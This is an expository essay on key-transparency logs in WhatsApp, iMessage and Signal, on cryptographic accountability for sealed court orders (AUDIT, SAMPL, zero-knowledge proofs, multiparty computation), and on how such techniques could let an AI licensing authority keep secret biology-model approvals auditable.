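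To check a chat with Alice, Bob opens her contact page. His phone requests a proof for her key and another for his own. It recomputes the root, checks WhatsApp's signature on it and compares the logged key with the one it has been using for Alice. If she has just registered a new phone, her key may still be in the queue, in which case the app tells Bob to try again later.

With every update, WhatsApp publishes an audit proof showing that the new tree keeps the old entries. It stores these proofs with Amazon under a setting that prevents anyone from changing or deleting them for five years. Anyone can download and verify them, but each is about 200 megabytes, according to Lawlor and Lewi's *WhatsApp Key Transparency*. WhatsApp publishes one every five minutes, so verifying all of them means downloading nearly 60 gigabytes a day.

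Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced in September 2024 that it was doing this work. Meunier and Galicer describe two checks in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. When a new root arrives, Cloudflare confirms that the root's number follows the previous one and that Cloudflare has not already signed a different root under that number. It then signs the root with the time. Afterwards, it runs the slower check of whether the new tree is a valid extension of the old one. The service's documentation, *Key Transparency Auditor*, confirms this order. The initial signature therefore shows only that the root is unique.

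When a user deletes an account, WhatsApp overwrites the contents of the account's entries with a fixed value called a tombstone. The hashes stay in the tree, but WhatsApp can no longer show what they stood for. A phone that encounters a tombstone has to trust the hash, but it does check that all older entries for that account are gone too, so WhatsApp can't erase a recent key while keeping an earlier one.

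An authority with the same power to delete could destroy evidence after an accident, which would have the same effect as losing an entry's random value. The company could still open the entry if it had kept the document and the random value, but it might not want to. The rules for an approval log should therefore forbid such deletions.

WhatsApp updates its key directory more often than it did in 2023. *If You Want to Encrypt It Really, Really Hardcore* (Fischer, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reported an update every minute, and *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi in March 2025, gave the interval as 30 seconds. As of February 2025, according to Fischer and colleagues, users had to start each check by hand, and only the Android app offered it. Users also couldn't look up the history of their own keys. The server could therefore give Bob a false key for Alice and restore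 the real one an hour later, and a check she made after that would not detect the false key.

In November 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, extended the system to Facebook Messenger, again with Cloudflare as auditor. Messenger logs a separate key for every device. According to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025), the directory already held billions of entries and was adding hundreds of thousands more roughly every two minutes.

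Operating at this scale causes problems that the designs don't show. Galicer and colleagues describe an incident in which WhatsApp could not publish updates, and the backlog made the next proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had planned for. If the log itself became corrupted, they write, WhatsApp would restore a backup or start again, perhaps from nothing, then agree on a new log with the auditor and release a new version of the app. An authority could use such a restart to remove an embarrassing approval, so auditors should keep the last root of the old log and check that every entry reappears in the new one.

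### iMessage

In 2023 Apple announced its system, Contact Key Verification, which users have to switch on. Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* reports that the log receives more than two billion entries a week, a number that the largest Certificate Transparency logs had taken about four years to collect.

A new key works immediately, before Apple has added it to the tree. The server issues a signed promise to add it within 48 hours, much like the signed timestamps in Certificate Transparency, and users' devices check that Apple does so. The devices also verify that important logs only grow, whereas WhatsApp relies on its auditor for this check.

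iPhones exchange log hashes to detect whether Apple's servers are showing different logs to different people. A small percentage of messages contain a recent hash inside the encrypted part, and the recipient's phone checks that the hash is consistent with its own view of the log.

In iMessage, Alice's devices regularly look up her own entry in the key directory and compare it with a list of her devices kept in encrypted storage that Apple can neither read nor change. If the directory shows a device that isn't on the list, Alice gets a warning. She is warned about a problem with Bob's entry only if both of them have switched on Contact Key Verification.

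Apple acknowledged that only third-party auditors can detect some inconsistencies. But it launched the system with an internal auditing service, explaining that it was still fixing bugs at this scale. It said it would share more about its plans for public auditing in 2024, but it does not appear to have announced any outside auditor since then. Users still have to trust Apple to audit itself for the inconsistencies that phones can't detect.

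### Signal

Signal introduced its version on August 11, 2026. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, explains that it combines a log in order of time with a prefix tree for each entry in the log. To find Alice's entry, Bob's phone checks whether she appears in the tree halfway through the log, then picks the half that must contain her first appearance and repeats the step. Even in a log of a billion entries, this takes at most about 30 steps. Alice's phone follows the same path when it checks her entry, so it examines the entries that Bob would rely on. (The real search also has to handle people who have changed their keys.)

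Three auditors, one each from Signal, Cloudflare and the security firm Trail of Bits, have to approve Signal's log. Trail of Bits wrote its own auditing software and takes no payment. The Signal app accepts a root only if it belongs to a version of the log that all three have signed within the last seven days. If a hacked server showed Bob a separate version, a single honest auditor could expose the split by refusing to sign it, though Bob's app might not warn him for up to a week.

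An authority's chips could similarly refuse to run any model unless independent auditors had recently signed the log. Auditors who found a missing or altered record could then stop models from running by refusing to sign. However, an auditor that went offline for a week could also stop every licensed model, whereas a Signal user whose check fails gets a warning and can still send messages. Requiring signatures from most of the auditors would be safer than requiring them from all.

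*Parakeet*, from which WhatsApp took parts of its design, requires more than two thirds of the witnesses to sign each update. With four witnesses, that means three. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so if no more than one of the four is dishonest, at least one honest witness would have to sign both versions of a split log, and honest witnesses sign only one. If the provider keeps ignoring a user's key change, the witnesses can forward her request and sign no further updates until the provider includes it.

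### What an auditor can vouch for

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is writing a common protocol for these directories, and Signal based its system on an earlier draft. The latest version, McMillion and Linker (2026), *Key Transparency Protocol*, is still a working-group draft, dated November 2, 2026. A companion document on the overall design is further along. The working group had agreed on that document's content by June but had not finished the paperwork for the next stage, according to the group's page, IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*.

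Under the draft, the auditor receives a short record of every update. If Alice gets a new phone, the record might contain:

```
time       14:02
added      position 6b1f...   commitment e09c...
removed    nothing
```

The auditor checks that the update's time is no earlier than the previous update's and that the new position was empty. If the operator removes an entry, the auditor checks that the entry had already appeared in one of the log's regular checkpoints, where its owner had a chance to see it. The auditor then recomputes the old root, compares it with its own records, computes the new root and may sign it.

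An auditor can vouch that each version of the directory follows from the last by permitted changes, and that the auditor itself has signed only one sequence of versions. According to *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026), it also learns the total number of changes, their order and their approximate times. The auditor can't read names or keys, and it can't tell a new user from an existing user with a new key, or a real change from a dummy one.

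The record also doesn't show whether a key is genuine. If the operator listed a false key for Alice at 14:02, the record would look the same, with one new position and one commitment. McMillion and Linker accept that an operator can still do this. They rely on the user to notice the false key and either have it removed or warn her contacts.

Users also have to trust the auditor not to conspire with the operator. McMillion describes two ways to avoid relying on that trust. Users can compare roots with each other, as iPhones do, or contact the log anonymously and check whether it gives them the same root as when they sign in. A journalist could use the anonymous method on an approval log, since an authority that didn't know who was asking wouldn't know which version to show.

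In a log of biology specifications, the auditor likewise couldn't tell a full list from an empty one.

### Why owners make secrecy workable

McMillion calls a user the owner of an entry if she either makes every change to it herself or must be informed of every change. A messaging directory can hide its contents from everyone else because of four facts about owners:

1. The owner knows the right answer. Alice's phone created her key, so it can compare the logged key with the original. This takes no judgement, and two honest people would never disagree about the result.
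2. The owner can see the entry. The provider opens it for her phone, which reveals no secret because she already knows what it should contain.
3. A wrong entry harms the owner. A false key may let somebody read her messages or impersonate her, so she has a reason to raise the alarm. Bob is at risk too, and he wants the same thing as she does.
4. Every entry has an owner. The provider can't put a false key under any user's name without creating an entry that this user could recognise as false.

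The auditors only have to make sure that Alice and Bob see the same directory, and never need to know what is in it. Certificate Transparency also relies on owners, and transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* names a domain's owner as the person who can verify certificates for it.

*Parakeet* shows how much depends on the owner. Its designers wanted the provider to be able to delete old entries, but this let the provider cheat. Suppose Alice's current key is version 10 and is several years old. The provider could delete that entry and the one marking version 9 as outdated, give Bob version 9, and restore both entries before Alice next checks. Malvai and colleagues found that auditors could catch this only by remembering everything the provider had ever deleted. They instead made the provider mark entries for deletion before deleting them, and Alice's phone has to check her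 history between the two steps. If it doesn't, she loses the protection for that period.

Many owners never check. Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 WhatsApp users in Germany and showed them the feature. Some felt slightly safer, others dismissed it as a sham, and a few felt less safe. The researchers think its real strengths are deterrence and the possibility of automating the checks further.

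Deterrence can work even if few people check, provided the operator doesn't know who they are. If one user in 100 checks, an operator who attacks 100 users at random has a 63% chance of attacking at least one who does. The protection is much weaker for a single target, such as a journalist who never checks. An approval log would have the same weakness, because each approval concerns one company and the authority knows which one.

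### A developer as the owner of its approval

The company that built the biology model is the obvious owner of the model's approval. The company already knows the case number and what it applied for, so the authority can open the entry for it without revealing anything new.

This would be a good defence against forgery. Suppose thieves copy the model, steal the authority's signing key and approve a version of the specification with no list, so that they can run the model on licensed chips. They log it under the company's case number as version 2. The company's software finds a version that nobody there requested, and the company has a strong reason to report it. The company would also report an approval that was stricter than agreed, since that would make its product less useful.

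But suppose the authority removes 300 items from the list as a favour to the company. The company looks up the entry, finds the list it asked for, and says nothing, because the omission saves it work and may let it launch sooner. It may not know that the list is inadequate, because checking it requires judging which substances are dangerous rather than comparing the entry with a key stored on its own phone.

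The people whom those 300 substances could harm would have a reason to object, but they have no entries of their own, can't open the company's entry, and mostly don't know it exists. In a messaging directory, the owner of an entry knows what it should contain, can see it, and suffers if it is wrong. In the approval log, the company can see the entry, experts may know what it should contain, and the public suffers if it is wrong.

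The company might also face lawsuits, lose customers or go bankrupt if its model helped someone make a weapon. That gives it a reason to be careful, but little reason to report the authority. Managers who worry about the missing items can make the model refuse those items anyway and keep the lenient approval, and managers who don't worry won't complain. Bankruptcy also limits what the company can lose, and the damage from a biological attack could be far greater.

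Google's *The Claimant Model* gives a method for finding this kind of gap. A log's designer lists every claim that an entry represents and names someone who can verify it. In the worked example, a phone maker logs its software updates. Its own security team can check that the hashes match its releases and that no version number appears twice, but an outside security company has to analyse the software to check it for malware.

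Sigsum, the log of signed checksums, uses the same method. In its *Claimant model*, only the publisher can verify that a checksum is its own. But if the checksum leads to source code that others can find and rebuild, the model lists any interested party as a possible verifier.

An entry for the biology model makes at least three claims:

| Claim | Who can verify it |
|---|---|
| This is the current approval for case 4711 | Anyone with the case number |
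| The specification is the one the company applied for | The company |
| The list leaves out nothing serious | An expert who may read the list |

Key directories need no counterpart to the third row, because a key that belongs to Alice is the right key for her entry.

### Rivals, insurers and regulators as stand-ins

Perhaps somebody else could take the owner's place. A good stand-in would lose something from a lax approval, be able to recognise one, and have access to the list.

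If the authority favours one company, rival developers meet the first two conditions, because they lose customers to a competitor with a less restricted model and they employ biologists who could spot a gap. Giving them access is harder, because showing every company's specification to its rivals would spread hazardous information and trade secrets.

The authority could avoid most of this problem by using the same list for everyone. It would log the list once, as "biology list, version 7", and every approval would publicly cite that entry. Each company could check its own copy against the logged version. An approval that cited a different list would be visible in the log, so nobody would need to read a rival's specification. This seems worth doing wherever the models are similar enough. Some models, such as one built for a vaccine laboratory, might justify an exception, but outsiders could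 at least count the exceptions.

However, rivals would not help if the list were too short for all of them. If the authority dropped 300 items from version 8, every developer would have less work and none would be at a disadvantage. They might even lobby for the change together. Rivals also have a reason to make false complaints that delay a competitor's launch, and only someone who can read the list can tell whether a complaint is true.

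An insurer seems more promising because it pays when something goes wrong. Suppose the law requires every developer to insure against harm from its models, and the insurer may read the list. If the missing items create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing $100 billion, the expected damage is $100 million a year. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million a year. It can cover that by raising the premium slightly, while the public bears the other 99% of the expected damage. An insurer that objected too often might lose the developer's business to one that didn't.

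Insurance could still give outsiders some information. If insurers had to publish their premiums, a sudden rise for one model would suggest that somebody who had read its specification was worried, without revealing any item on the list. The signal would be vague, since premiums also depend on the company's finances and how many people use the model.

A second regulator's job would be to find mistakes, so it would not need to profit from them. The law could require the biology authority to open every entry to a public health agency with its own experts. The agency would notice if a list became shorter, and its officials would probably fear the blame for an accident more than they valued one company's launch date. But if both bodies answer to a minister who wants the model released, the agency may keep quiet too. A foreign regulator would be more independent, and its own population would be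 at risk, but the authority is unlikely to show it a classified list.

A regulator in this role would be an inspector allowed to read the secret contents and report on them. Outsiders would have to trust its judgement, but the regulator could at least use the log to confirm that it had been given the approved version, as a judge reading in private could.

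## Logging sealed court orders

American judges already approve many requests in secret. A judge can order a company to hand over a customer's emails or phone records, seal the order so the public cannot read it, and forbid the company to tell the customer. Outsiders have to trust that the judge, the police and the company followed the rules. Lawyers and cryptographers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, and their designs are the closest precedent for a log of secret approvals.

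### Seals that nobody lifts

Much of this work began with the complaints of Stephen Smith, who approved such orders himself as a federal magistrate judge in Houston. In his 2012 article *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered*, he accepted that an ongoing investigation needs secrecy, because a suspect who learned of it might flee or destroy evidence. But judges usually sealed their orders "until further order of the court", and they almost never issued one. Of the 3,886 surveillance orders that Houston's magistrate judges issued on these terms between 1995 and 2007, 99.8% were still secret in 2008, all but about eight.

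Smith later began sealing orders for 180 days, with extensions if the government asked. He told the Texas blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) that very few investigations, if any, needed secrecy for more than a year.

His second complaint was that hardly anyone appeals. The person under surveillance has the best reason to, but doesn't know about the order. The company knows, but it loses little by complying and the government pays most of its costs. If a judge refuses an order, the government can appeal, but it risks an unfavourable precedent and can instead wait for another judge to come on duty. No appeals court ruled on the legal standard for tracking mobile phones until 2010, although magistrate judges were by then issuing tens of thousands of tracking orders a year. Companies sometimes object. According to Just Security, Microsoft sued over gag orders after they had damaged its relations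 with customers. The developer of the biology model is in a similar position to these companies, except that its customers are unlikely to complain about a lenient approval.

Nobody knew how many orders there were. Smith estimated that federal magistrate judges had issued more than 30,000 in 2006, over thirty times the yearly caseload of the secret court that handles foreign intelligence. The figure is rough because he extrapolated it from the records of three districts. The law required the Justice Department to report every year on one kind of surveillance, but the department sent Congress no reports for 2004 to 2008 until a Senate staffer asked.

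### A public cover sheet

Smith proposed that a prosecutor fill in and sign a one-page cover sheet for every application, which would almost always be public even if the order was sealed. One might read:

```
agency              FBI
legal authority     Stored Communications Act
type of order       email contents
suspected crime     wire fraud
recipient           an email provider
sealed?             yes, for 180 days
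notice delayed?     yes, for 90 days
related cases       none
```

Anyone could count the sheets, and a journalist could ask for the order after 180 days. But a careful criminal could also read the sheets and might guess that the police were watching him. The sheet also can't show that the order released later is the original, or that the police asked the company only for what the judge had approved. Frankle and colleagues designed a system called AUDIT to deal with these problems. It combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation.

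### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a reader that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An honest prover can always convince the reader of a true statement, and there is almost no chance that a dishonest prover could pass off a false one.

Suppose the police have logged a Pedersen commitment to an account number, C = g^m h^r, and want to prove that they can open it. They could do so by revealing m and r, but that would expose the account. Instead they do the following:

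1. They pick two random numbers, a and b, and send the reader A = g^a h^b.
2. The reader replies with a random number c.
3. They send back u = a + c × m and v = b + c × r, both modulo q.
4. The reader accepts if g^u h^v = A × C^c.

With the toy values used earlier (p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, h = 3), an account number of 5 and a random value of 4 give C = 16. If the police pick a = 3 and b = 2, then A = 72, which is 3 modulo 23. If the reader sends c = 2, the police answer with u = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and v = 10. The reader computes 2^2 × 3^10 and 3 × 16^2, and both equal 9 modulo 23.

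Police who didn't know m and r could prepare a correct answer for only one value of c, because anyone with correct answers for two different values could subtract one from the other and work out m and r. With a realistically large q, the chance of guessing c in advance is negligible.

The reader learns nothing about the account because she could have produced the same numbers herself by choosing c, u and v first and then calculating an A that fits. She is convinced only because the police had to send A before they saw c. A public log has no single reader to choose c, so the police would compute c as a hash of A and C, much as the provider does in a VRF proof.

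To prove that two commitments contain the same account number, the police run this procedure on both with the same a and c. The answer u must then be the same for both.

Frankle and colleagues use salted SHA-256 hashes as commitments, which don't allow this kind of arithmetic, so they add a SNARK, a general method for producing a very short proof that a calculation on hidden data was done correctly. Their SNARK needs a one-time setup, and anyone who kept the random numbers from it could forge proofs of false statements. They suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate these numbers jointly. The proofs are then sound as long as at least one institution behaves honestly and destroys its part.

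### What each party posts in AUDIT

Judges, police and companies all write to one public log:

1. When a judge issues an order, she posts a commitment to it and the date on which the seal expires. She can add as much of the cover sheet as the court is willing to publish.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to it, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches the order. For example, they might prove that the email address in both is the same. To make this possible, the judge gives them the random value from her commitment along with the order.
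3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the commitment that the police posted. If it hands over the data, it posts a commitment to its reply and a proof that the reply stays within the order.
4. Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment. If she refuses, the public knows that a particular order is overdue.

The public expiry dates deal with Smith's complaint about forgotten seals. The proofs guard against dishonest police. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT, no judge would have logged an order for that phone, so the prosecutor couldn't have produced a valid proof.

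The prototype can prove only that a party can open a commitment, that two commitments have the same contents, or that a commitment matches some member of a group. Proving that the email addresses match doesn't show that the police asked for the right dates. Frankle and colleagues say that other comparisons, such as "less than", are possible in principle.

On a computer with 16 processor cores, producing a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, which is short compared with the hours or days that officials already spend on an order. Each proof is 287 bytes, so 30,000 would take up less than 9 megabytes. Verifying the simplest kinds of proof took a few milliseconds. The police also need a file of up to several hundred megabytes for each type of proof, but people who only verify proofs don't need it.

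An AI licensing authority couldn't simply copy AUDIT, because Frankle and colleagues trust judges to log every order, though they allow for judges who forget to lift a seal. In a log of AI approvals, the authority takes the judge's place, but it is also the body the log is meant to expose. Proofs like those in AUDIT could still show that a company had kept within its approval.

### Totals without pooling the records

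Smith also wanted totals, but a court may not want other courts to see its figures. Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing the data to one another.

Suppose three judges want to know how many orders they have issued altogether. Each splits her number into three shares and sends one to each of three servers. She picks the first two shares at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to her number, keeping only the last three digits of the sum:

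| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum (last three digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 417 | 905 | 690 | 12 |
| Judge B | 233 | 518 | 256 | 7 |
| Judge C | 864 | 72 | 94 | 30 |
| Server's total | 514 | 495 | 40 | 49 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result, and the three results give the total of 49. Combining two servers' shares wouldn't reveal that Judge A had issued 12 orders, because without the third share every number is equally possible.

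The United States has about 900 federal judges, so AUDIT has the servers of the twelve regional courts of appeals compute totals for them. Each judge splits her number into twelve shares, sends one to each server, and can then go offline. Her number stays secret as long as at least one of the servers is secure. With this arrangement, computing a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds. When all the judges took part in the computation directly, a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and a single judge losing her connection would have halted it.

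Questions such as "How many judges issued more than ten orders for Google's data?" take much longer, because the servers have to exchange messages repeatedly to compare hidden numbers. With the twelve servers, the prototype handled nearly 250 judges in about the time it needed for 35 judges computing as equals. All these tests ran on one computer, and the times for the twelve servers don't include sending the shares. The computation would be slower in real courts, but they need the figures only once or twice a year.

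The servers can't tell whether a judge entered the right number. As one remedy, each judge could log a Pedersen commitment to her number. The servers could then add up the random values used in the commitments as well as the numbers, and anyone could check both totals against the product of the commitments. A judge could still commit to a false number, but she couldn't later deny having committed to it.

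Licensing authorities in several countries could use multiparty computation to publish a joint total, such as the number of approvals that departed from the standard biology list, without showing one another their files. A single authority wouldn't need it, since it already has all its own records.

### Hiding which judge signed

In a district with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it saw that the local judge had approved any surveillance. Frankle and colleagues suggest that a regional court could post entries for all its judges. Alternatively, judges could use a group or ring signature, which shows only that some member of a group signed. A ring signature is in effect a zero-knowledge proof that the signer holds one of a list of private keys. With a group signature, a manager can identify the signer later.

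A group signature seems better for an accountability log because the group's manager can still find out who was responsible. An AI authority could use one to hide whether its biology or hacking department signed an approval, and an inspector could act as the manager.

The proofs can also reveal the judge, because each one normally points to a particular order. The police can avoid this by proving that their request matches one of the last 100 or 1,000 orders without saying which. In the tests, a proof covering 1,000 orders took about a third of a second to verify. However, outsiders then can't tell whether 50 requests all rely on the same order. To show this, the police could attach a tag to each request, computed from the order's secret random value, and prove that they had computed it correctly. Requests under the same order would share a tag that doesn't reveal which order it was.

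### An enforcer between the police and the company

*SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) objects that AUDIT relies on the police and the company to log regularly and to report each other's lapses. It adds an independent enforcer and suggests that the Justice Department's inspector general could fill that role.

The judge gives the enforcer the part of the order that contains the suspect's pseudonym and the permitted dates. The police send their request to the enforcer, who checks that it stays within those limits before passing it to the company. The company's reply also goes through the enforcer, who can read only the dates of the emails because the emails are encrypted. After the enforcer approves the reply, the company gives the police the key. At each step, someone posts a signed hash to a public blockchain.

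The user's software signs the root of a Merkle tree for each batch of messages as the company stores them, to prevent the company from inventing emails. The enforcer can then check each email against a root that the user signed before the investigation. For 30 suspects and 50 days of email, the cryptographic checks took about ten seconds.

Panwar and colleagues also argue that AUDIT's proofs show only that the police know what the order contains, not that they are complying with it. This is partly fair. A proof that two email addresses match does show some compliance, but AUDIT's prototype can't detect a request for too many months of email, and the enforcer can. However, the enforcer would require email companies to change how they store everyone's messages, and every user's software to sign them, even for people nobody suspects.

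### Events that never reach the log

All these designs depend on someone making the log entry, and AUDIT has no technical remedy if the police and a company agree to log nothing. The enforcer doesn't solve this either, because the police and the company could bypass it; Panwar and colleagues assume that they don't.

Such cooperation can be well-intentioned. Panwar and colleagues cite a report in which the Justice Department's inspector general found that phone company employees had given the FBI records in response to spoken or emailed requests, without any legal process. The employees believed they were helping with major terrorism investigations.

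Frankle and colleagues leave such cases to the courts. If prosecutors use the data as evidence, the judge should check that the log contains the proper entries. But this protects only people who go on trial. Smith describes a lawsuit in which the government had to list the prosecutions of people whose phones it had tracked without showing probable cause. The government found 255 over about seven years, while judges issued thousands of orders allowing this tracking. Most of the people tracked were probably never charged, so no trial judge would have looked for their entries.

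A log can still make this kind of misconduct riskier. If the law requires an entry for every order, a leaked order with no entry is evidence of a violation, and a whistleblower doesn't have to prove the officials' motives. Every extra person who has to keep quiet also makes a leak more likely.

Logging is easier to enforce for AI approvals than for court orders. A phone company employee can read out a record whether or not anyone has logged the request, but chips that require an inclusion proof will reject an unlogged approval. A company could evade this check only by tampering with the chips or using unlicensed ones.

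### Proofs about secret laws

Frankle and colleagues describe a system in which the rules are public and only the orders are secret. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, consider cases where the rules are secret too, as they may be in foreign intelligence. They propose public records with zero-knowledge proofs that the secret actions follow the secret rules.

For example, a secret rule might require an agency to delete recordings within 90 days. The agency logs a commitment to the rule. When it deletes a recording after 60 days, it logs a commitment to a record of the deletion and proves that the hidden record satisfies the hidden rule. Outsiders don't learn either number, but they know the agency didn't invent a more convenient rule afterwards, because nobody can backdate an entry. One version can make an agency pay a fee for breaking a rule without revealing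 what the agency did.

The proof shows only that the agency followed some fixed rule. A rule that permits everything would pass the same test, so outsiders still need another reason to believe that the rule is lawful or sensible.

Goldwasser has since worked with lawyers on other official secrets. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) discusses regulators whose software would be easier to evade if they disclosed how it worked. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues) considers police software that has to stay hidden to be effective, although defendants have a right to challenge the evidence it produces. A proof can help in such cases, but it shows only that the software has the properties someone thought to check, so it can miss an unexpected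 fault that a defence expert might find by reading the software.

### Whether a secret rule can be legitimate

Some critics would object to secret law even if officials could prove that they had followed it perfectly. Goldwasser and Park begin with a passage from Kafka in which a small group of nobles keeps the laws secret. The people are convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but still find it painful to live under laws they don't know. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm what these people already believe, but the laws would still be secret. Similarly, Garland (2020), writing for the D.C. Circuit, traced the public's right to see court records to a democratic country's antipathy to "secret law".

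One reply is that the objection applies to some rules more than others. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details of spending on a new weapon, but he couldn't imagine an emergency that would justify a secret law creating a new crime. People can't obey a criminal law they have never seen. The biology specification is more like the weapon spending, because it binds a developer who has read it, and nobody else can break it by accident.

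This reply addresses unfairness to those who must obey the rule, but the public still bears the risk if the list is inadequate and can't argue for a better one. Proofs might even give officials an excuse to keep more rules secret. But without proofs, officials may keep the rule secret anyway, as with the thousands of sealed orders in Houston. Proofs therefore seem worth having for the listed items, which must stay secret regardless, but they are a poor reason to hide a rule that the authority could publish.

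Court orders also have an advantage over hazardous lists because most can eventually become public. Frankle told MIT News in 2018 that secrecy in surveillance "can't be permanent".

### What courts have adopted

In August 2018, according to MIT News, AUDIT's designers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, and Smith hoped court administrators would take up the idea. Two federal courts have made changes that are simpler than AUDIT and closer to Smith's cover sheet.

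The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, asked the federal court to reveal how often the government used secret surveillance. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represented the paper, prosecutors and the court clerk agreed to track several kinds of warrantless request and report on them every six months. The Stranger (2019) described this as a pilot programme. Techdirt's *Seattle Newspaper Wins Federal Court Case, Opens Up Reporting* explains that the reports list case numbers and the main crime under investigation.

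In Washington, the journalist Jason Leopold began a similar case in 2013. Prosecutors and the clerk agreed to use a standard format for some applications and to publish lists of cases twice a year, after a six-month delay. The district court refused to go much further because unsealing the records would take too much work. Garland reversed that decision in 2020, ruling that the workload can affect how and when a court releases a record, but not whether it does. The district court issued a standing order on public access in January 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (*Federal court issues win for public access, ending nine-year unsealing effort*).

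Readers of these lists have to trust the clerk not to leave anything out or alter a document before its release. But the lists provide totals and identify records that journalists can request, and the six-month delay makes them much less useful to suspects. An AI licensing authority could publish a similar list from its first day, with a commitment beside each entry to prevent later changes. The law that creates the authority should require this, since it took Leopold nearly nine years to get comparable access through the courts.

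## Proving facts about a secret specification

Under the designs for sealed court orders, police can prove that one hidden record matches another. An authority could go further and prove that its hidden specification meets a standard everyone can read. Let S be the secret specification and P a public minimum rule, for example that a model must refuse to help with any of 70 well-known toxins. The log would hold a commitment C and, next to it, a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

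> The authority knows S and r such that C = Commit(S, r) and S ⇒ P.

The arrow means that S implies P, so any model that obeys S also obeys P. S may be stricter than P but not laxer. If S is the list of 5,000 items, it implies P as long as all 70 toxins are on the list and both rules define "help" the same way. Outsiders learn nothing about the other 4,930 items.

The claim that a particular model M obeys S, written M ⊨ S, needs its own proof. If S ⇒ P and M ⊨ S are both true, M also obeys P. Proving M ⊨ S is much harder, because a large AI model consists of billions of numbers and people can send it an almost unlimited variety of requests. A specification may be only a few pages long, and the authority has to prove S ⇒ P just once for all the models it approves under S.

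### Checking a proof without seeing it

If S implies P, no situation can satisfy S and break P. The formula "S and not P" is then unsatisfiable, meaning it is false however its variables are set. Programs called SAT solvers search for settings that make a formula true and, if none exist, can produce a proof of that.

Suppose P requires the model to refuse any request about ricin. Let i mean that a request concerns ricin, l that it concerns a listed item, and r that the model refuses. "S and not P" then consists of four clauses, each a set of alternatives of which at least one must be true:

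```
1.  not i, or l     (S: ricin is a listed item)
2.  not l, or r     (S: the model refuses listed items)
3.  i               (not P: the request concerns ricin)
4.  not r           (not P: the model does not refuse)
```

The resolution rule takes two clauses, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation, and combines them into a clause without that variable. Applying it to clauses 1 and 2 removes l and gives "not i, or r". Combining this with clause 3 leaves "r", and combining that with clause 4 leaves an empty clause, which cannot be true. The four clauses therefore cannot all be true, so S implies P.

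Anyone can check these three steps, but reading them reveals what is in S. Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge*, built a system called ZKUNSAT that proves such steps exist without showing them. It gives each alternative a code number and turns each clause into a polynomial that is zero at the codes of its alternatives. If "not i" has the code 2, l has 3, "not l" has 5 and r has 7, clause 1 becomes (X − 2)(X − 3), clause 2 becomes (X − 5)(X − 7), and their combination becomes (X − 2)(X − 7). The step is correct because

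```
(X − 7) × clause 1  =  combination × (X − 3)
(X − 2) × clause 2  =  combination × (X − 5)
```

The prover commits to all these polynomials, including the extra factors on the left, and proves that both equations hold at a random value of X. Two different polynomials of this size agree at no more than three values, so a false step would almost certainly fail. ZKUNSAT also keeps the clauses in a hidden table and proves that each step uses clauses from it. The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the largest clause.

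Luo and colleagues tested ZKUNSAT on safety proofs for Linux and Windows drivers, and it verified each in under five minutes. Proofs about programs that use floating-point arithmetic took from three minutes to about three hours. ZKUNSAT ran out of memory on one with 600,000 steps.

Memory is still the main obstacle. In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) tested ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs from a 2002 solver competition. With a memory limit of 32 gigabytes, it verified 220. SAT solvers usually derive a new clause through a chain of several steps, and ZKUNSAT stores every intermediate result. Storing only the end of each chain would save memory but reveal the chain's length. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore pad short chains and split long ones so that each has exactly 16 steps. This raised the number of verified proofs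 to 357, and all but seven of the rest still ran out of memory. Modern competition problems tend to produce much larger proofs, but a proof that 70 named toxins are on a list would need only a few hundred steps.

ZKUNSAT is also difficult to use with a public log because it convinces only a verifier who takes part in the exchange and holds a secret key. Other readers would have to trust that verifier's report of the result. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention an alternative, ZK-ProVer, whose proofs anyone can check later, but it needed up to ten times as much memory in some tests.

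### When the formula is secret too

Luo and colleagues designed ZKUNSAT mainly for formulas that the verifier can read. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) point out in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that if the formula is hidden, a dishonest prover can add a contradiction to it. For instance, the authority's specification S might require a model both to refuse and to answer some obscure request. Nothing could satisfy S, so nothing could satisfy S while breaking a rule P, whatever P is. The authority could therefore "prove" that S implies any rule.

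Shen and colleagues prevent this by splitting the formula into a secret part and a public part, which here would be S and "not P". The prover has to show that:

- the public part is correct
- the two parts together are unsatisfiable
- the secret part on its own is satisfiable
- the two parts share only the variables they are meant to share, such as the request and the model's answer.

The system is intended for companies that want to prove a secret circuit does the same job as a public design. Adders for numbers of up to ten bits took three to six seconds. A component of the AES cipher took 83 minutes, or 29 with a shortcut that reveals more about the structure of the proof.

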